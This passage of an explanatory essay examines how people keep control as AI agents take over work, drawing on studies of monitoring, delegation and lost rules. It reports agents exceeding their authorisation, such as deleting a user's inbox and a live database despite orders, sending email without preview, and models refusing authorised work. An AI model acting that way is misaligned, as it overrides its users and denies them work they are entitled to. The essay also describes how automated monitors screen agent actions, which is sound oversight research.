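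The estimate is rough. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out about 15,000 tasks sampled from Anthropic's internal records, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation. An AI may misjudge how much work AI does. The 26% also measures only who carries out the work, and people could still supervise all of it and decide what the company should research. What that supervision involves matters more for human control than who carries out the work.

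Anthropic reports that in August an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50, or one in 2,000, go to a human. This may be a sensible use of people's time, since no staff could read every flagged transcript, but machines now do most of the oversight as well.

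Delegating seems to bring a large advantage. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Even at the lower figures, a company that did its research without AI would steadily fall behind.

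Competitors could avoid this by agreeing on limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt "common limits". Under these limits, companies would not make models more capable than a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says companies must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But the proposed limits apply to how capable a model is, not how much a company delegates to it.

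In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development. If they agreed to slow down and the share of research that Claude leads levelled off, competition had probably been driving the increase. If the share kept rising, Anthropic's staff were probably delegating because it was easier or worked better. Outsiders would need good access to check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

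A separate comparison of firms in the same market would show whether personal limits still matter under competition. Some firms have customers or staff who insist on human decisions, and others don't. If the firms facing this pressure delegate less and stay in business, people's limits are restraining firms. If both groups delegate equally, or the more cautious firms go bankrupt, those limits make little difference unless people enforce them together, as the screenwriters tried to do.

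### Whether laws can hold a limit that people would drop

A law can spare people from defending a limit every time they are tired or in a hurry. It can also bind all the firms in a market, so that none loses business by keeping a person in charge.

The European Union already has such a rule. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

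The consent exception lets people give up the limit for convenience. Someone who wants a loan today may agree to an automated decision without much thought. She can still ask for a person to review it, but she has to know this and make the effort, so the law best protects people who would have insisted on the limit anyway.

A company could also try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan, even if someone at the bank nominally has the final say. But a court can only rule on cases that people bring, and most applicants never see how a lender reached its decision.

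Kulveit and colleagues also recommend rules that require human oversight, but they regard legal limits on AI's influence as stopgaps. A country that keeps people in roles AI could do faster and more cheaply may come under pressure to relax its rules if its rivals have no such rules. Jedlička is more hopeful about differences between countries. The EU has stricter AI laws than the United States, and its tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it cope with the disruption. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths rather than all end up in a global and permanent loss of control.

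Weapons are the hardest case because the states writing the rules are competitors and would have to obey them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the talks have not produced a binding treaty, so it is unclear whether governments would keep to a limit they agreed on. The talks work by consensus, which lets a single state block an agreement, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

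Regulators could test whether the EU's rule preserves real human control by including automated decisions they know are wrong among the files that human reviewers check. If the reviewers corrected most of them, the law would be preserving a limit that many applicants would have given up. If they approved nearly all of them, people would have the final say in name only. The best evidence that an international rule can limit autonomous weapons would be a state that gave up a useful system because of the rule while a rival still had one.

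## How an assistant can respect the limits its user has stated

The EU's rule on automated decisions protects people when institutions judge them. For most decisions about their own lives, people have to set limits for their AI agents themselves. Suppose a user named Maya tells her agent, "I choose my own medical treatment." Over the next year, the agent has to record this rule, work out what it covers, keep it through many long conversations, recognise when it applies to cases that don't look medical, and respond sensibly if she wants to drop it. It can fail at any of these steps, even if Maya and the agent's developer both want the rule to hold.

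### Recording the rule

The simplest record of a limit is the user's own sentence in the conversation. A more formal one is a setting that always allows an action, requires the agent to ask first, or forbids it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such settings on 113 US residents who didn't work in software. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the day's tasks.

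One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model decided which actions needed approval. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Extra actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
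| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model, then the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. When it did, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action individually. The strictest people may have chosen "never", which would leave their refusals out of the 66.8%, but counting every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal would lower the approval rate only to about 58%.

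The result is less bad than it sounds, because Yan counted any action the task didn't require as extra, and some participants may have wanted the $12 insurance. Nobody could lose real money. Yan also recruited some of the third group's participants separately, after the random assignment had ended.

A "never" rule suits a decision that Maya really wants to reserve for herself, since an "ask" rule would leave her tapping a button again. But "never" is less convenient and makes her predict in January what she will want in June. Many participants may have chosen "ask" for these reasons.

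### Settling what the rule covers

Maya's sentence doesn't specify whether the agent may suggest a different dose, compare hospitals or reorder her tablets. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their instructions. They built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents doing so. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models.

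More reasoning made practically no difference to how often agents overstepped, with a rate of 19.3% at a low setting and 19.1% at a high one. Agents weren't significantly more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than in response to malicious instructions planted by the researchers (17.6%).

Agents that asked the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to see. Asking would probably also help less with real people, because the simulated user refused every unauthorised proposal, while Yan's participants approved many of them.

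Models have also tended not to ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. It used 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours, and an AI model scored the answers.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
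| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial detail | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Prefers an unusual value to something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

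On clarifying questions, 12 of the older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and each test was a single message, so the scores are weak evidence about an agent that works for someone all year. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when acting than they should by their own judgement.

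Even a clear instruction can give an agent more authority than its user intended. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. For a task in which it drafted and sent an email to a professor, they rated their trust in it at 3.10 out of 5 and their wish to approve its actions at 4.65. For a task with higher stakes, finding the right file to submit for a grade, the ratings were 3.80 and 2.40. Students could still check the file because the agent only identified it, but they could not take back a sent email.

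All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted beyond what its user would have authorised, even if it acted well. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, although the schedule was useful.

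Errors may still explain part of the regret. The students rated the email's success at 3.70, while every other task scored at least 4.30. They also all did the tasks in the same order, with an agent that happened to send emails without a preview. One student regretted an instruction that the agent had followed. The student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it.

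Maya's agent could reduce this problem by asking her about a few specific cases on the day she states the rule. For example, it could ask whether it may move a dose by an hour, switch to a cheaper brand or cancel a check-up. These questions would take her a minute, though she might answer carelessly because none of the cases has come up yet.

### Keeping the rule when the conversation gets long

An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. The summary may leave out Maya's rule.

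In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had left out the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30 sessions. Summaries left out the instruction in 75 sessions overall, so the agent usually didn't delete emails even when the instruction was missing. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

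The experiment is based on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her real inbox. According to Yan, it didn't stop when she told it to. In another well-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

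In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, only 17% of such rules survived compaction on average, but most of the models writing the summaries were fairly small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Newer models may do better.

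Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. They suggest this is because a summary keeps what the agent needs to finish the job. The agent can also recover many lost details from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Maya's rule has the same weakness, because her calendar shows when she takes her tablets but not who may change the time.

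Where the software stores a rule greatly affects whether an agent keeps following it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents the same rules in different places and then compacted the conversation. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation and that software often preserves. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's instruction and by 45 when it was in the agent's memory.

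Compaction also did far more damage to an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, than to general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models often refuse to break the general norms even without a rule. Maya's limit is more like the spending limit. Most people would consider moving a tablet by an hour harmless and helpful, so if the agent loses her rule, nothing else is likely to stop it from moving the tablet.

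A summary can also add something the user never said. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary records the next step as sending the list. After compaction, the agent can't tell its own plan from an established fact, so it sends every title it found. Maya's agent might suggest an evening dose, record "move dose to evening" as the next step, and then change the dose time. The proposed remedy is to remove entries from the summary that nothing in the original conversation supports.

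The best-tested way to avoid losing rules is to keep them separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, collect any rules in a register and attach it after compaction. Over 90% of the rules survived, and the model then followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Chen reinserted the rules unchanged after each compaction, which cut violations from 30% to zero. The rules took up about as much space as a short paragraph. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) also recovered many lost rules by detecting them and putting them back.

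The same register could carry Maya's rule into each new session if the software loads it every time. These experiments mostly tested single conversations, so they are weaker evidence about whether a rule would last a year. A register that only adds rules would keep ones Maya has withdrawn, so she needs to be able to see and edit it.

### Recognising near cases

A perfectly preserved rule still fails if the agent doesn't realise that it applies. Many decisions that affect Maya's treatment look like something else:

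| What the agent might do | How it might classify this |
|---|---|
| Move a tablet reminder after a late dinner | Scheduling |
| Reorder her tablets from a cheaper brand | Shopping |
| Cancel a check-up that clashes with a meeting | Calendar management |
| Switch her to an insurance plan that excludes her doctor | Personal finance |

Yan built a filter that sits between an agent and its tools and uses an AI model to classify each tool by its possible consequences. In a simulation, the filter missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

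The filter has another weakness for Maya, because it checks a tool's description rather than what the agent is using the tool for. It would probably classify a calendar tool as harmless, so the agent could use it to reschedule all her tablets. To catch this, the software would have to check each action, which takes more judgement and leaves more room for error. But that would still be safer than relying only on a reminder, which the agent can ignore.

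Near cases are harder when following the rule would prevent the assistant from reaching a goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking the limits in their instructions, so the right response was to stop without finishing. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the limits more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 35.6 percentage points, and did 10 points better on the tasks when there were no limits. A more capable model can therefore also be more restrained, though the comparison covers only two models. Maya would create a similar conflict if she asked her agent to get her blood pressure below a certain number by Friday.

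An agent can also apply a limit too widely. *DelegationBench* cites one study in which models often refused authorised actions that looked risky. It cites another in which models judging proposed actions held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. If Maya's agent wouldn't explain a blood-pressure reading because treatment is her decision, it would withhold information she never meant to refuse. She might delete the rule to get an answer. When a case is unclear, the agent could ask her once and save her answer as an example for next time.

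### Why more approval requests are not a remedy

An assistant still needs to recognise near cases, because if it asks Maya about everything, she may approve a reserved decision without reviewing it. The evidence on coding agents showed that people approve most requests and often don't review them. If Maya gets 50 requests a day, one of them a reserved decision, and reads one in ten more or less at random, she has a 10% chance of reviewing that decision.

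| Requests per day | Requests she reads | Chance that she reads the reserved one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% |

If a reserved decision came up once a month, she would read roughly one of the 12 each year. If the agent became more cautious and sent 100 requests a day, she would have to read twice as many to keep her chance of seeing each one at 10%.

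The calculation assumes that a request involving a reserved decision looks like any other request. Maya would probably notice a request worded "stop taking your tablets", but she could easily miss one worded "update 8 a.m. reminder".

A better remedy is to handle reserved decisions separately. Ordinary requests would get standing permission or the usual approve button, while anything about treatment would go to a different screen. That screen could show the agent's suggestion and reasons but have no approve button, so Maya would have to make the change herself. Sending fewer requests isn't enough by itself, since Yan's rule-writers got fewer requests than people who were asked to approve every action, yet approved more of the extra actions.

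The extra effort is deliberate, but it could do harm. Someone with poor eyesight or a complicated set of prescriptions might miss doses because the agent can't make a change for her. She may reasonably prefer to let it make small changes and have a pharmacist check them every week.

### When the user wants to lift the limit

In June, Maya comes home exhausted and tells the agent to pick a time for the new tablets and set it up. She might want a single exception or a permanent change, or she might have forgotten her rule. The agent should remind her of the rule and ask what she wants. It shouldn't treat one message she sent while tired as permission to make these decisions for the rest of the year.

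HumanAgencyBench's test of deferring important decisions comes close to this situation. Its simulated users said they would act on the answer and gave reasons, such as stress, for wanting the model to decide. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on average, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical response expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action.

A low score isn't necessarily a failure. These users never said they wanted to keep the decision, and refusing to give them a recommendation could be paternalistic. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers against treating the scores as targets. The test would be more relevant to Maya's case if half of the simulated users had said in an earlier message that they wanted to keep the decision. A model that respects limits should then treat the two halves differently.

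Developers' written rules treat users' limits in different ways. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells it to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and accepts forms of reliance that she would endorse on reflection. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more procedural. For long tasks with real-world side effects, it requires the assistant and user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do. The assistant must keep to this scope until the user changes it, and must stop when a certain time or condition is reached unless the user confirms the scope again.

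The Model Spec's approach is easier to check. It also has a useful default, because the agent's permission expires rather than the user's limit. If Maya forgets about it, the decision comes back to her. Anthropic's approach offers more guidance when she asks to lift the rule, since the model can consider whether she would be glad of it later. But the model then has to judge what is good for her, which makes paternalism more likely. Neither document shows how the models behave in practice.

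A cooling-off period needs less judgement. Under Britain's rules for online gambling, a customer who lowers her deposit limit gets the lower limit as soon as possible, but one who raises it has to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm. Maya's agent could likewise tighten a limit immediately and loosen it the next day. The comparison isn't perfect, because gambling can be compulsive in a way that managing tablets usually isn't.

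The wait would inconvenience Maya fairly little, because her rule restricts only the agent and she can still move the tablet herself that evening. It would also be less paternalistic if she, rather than a company, chose the wait and its length when she wrote the rule. She can still change her mind, but the change takes effect a day later. The wait would be a bigger problem if she were too ill to act, so she would need to name someone in advance who could lift the rule for her.

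A limit can also stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. Sim and colleagues describe this problem with advance care plans, in which people record their wishes for treatment near the end of life. The plans are supposed to be part of a continuing conversation, but people rarely revise them. Many don't know they can, and clinicians often can't get forms completed elsewhere.

Maya's agent could avoid this by showing her all her limits every six months, with what it did and declined to do under each. She could then keep, tighten or loosen them. The record might also show drift, for example if the agent had moved her tablets 30 times and called it scheduling. She may click through the review without reading it, as she does with other requests, but she is more likely to read two reviews a year than 50 requests a day.

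Between reviews, the agent should never propose lifting a limit. Suppose each time it leaves a decision to its user, it offers to handle the next one, and she has a 5% chance of agreeing. After 20 offers, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After a year of weekly offers, it is about 93%. Because a single yes may be permanent while a refusal lasts only until the next offer, an agent that keeps asking will probably get permission eventually, even if she is against it nearly every time.

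The objection is that Maya might never learn that the agent has become much better at managing medication, or that her rule is causing her trouble. The six-monthly review could include these facts without recommending a change. If she asks the agent whether the rule still makes sense, it should answer honestly, because the restriction only stops it from raising the subject itself.

Companies have a reason to resist this, because people who delegate more will probably use an agent more and pay more for it. A company could follow the restriction and still word its reviews so that loosening a limit sounds modern and keeping it sounds fussy. An outside evaluator could check for this by giving a neutral version to a randomly chosen group of users. If far fewer of them loosened their limits, the company's wording would be responsible for much of the loosening among its other users.
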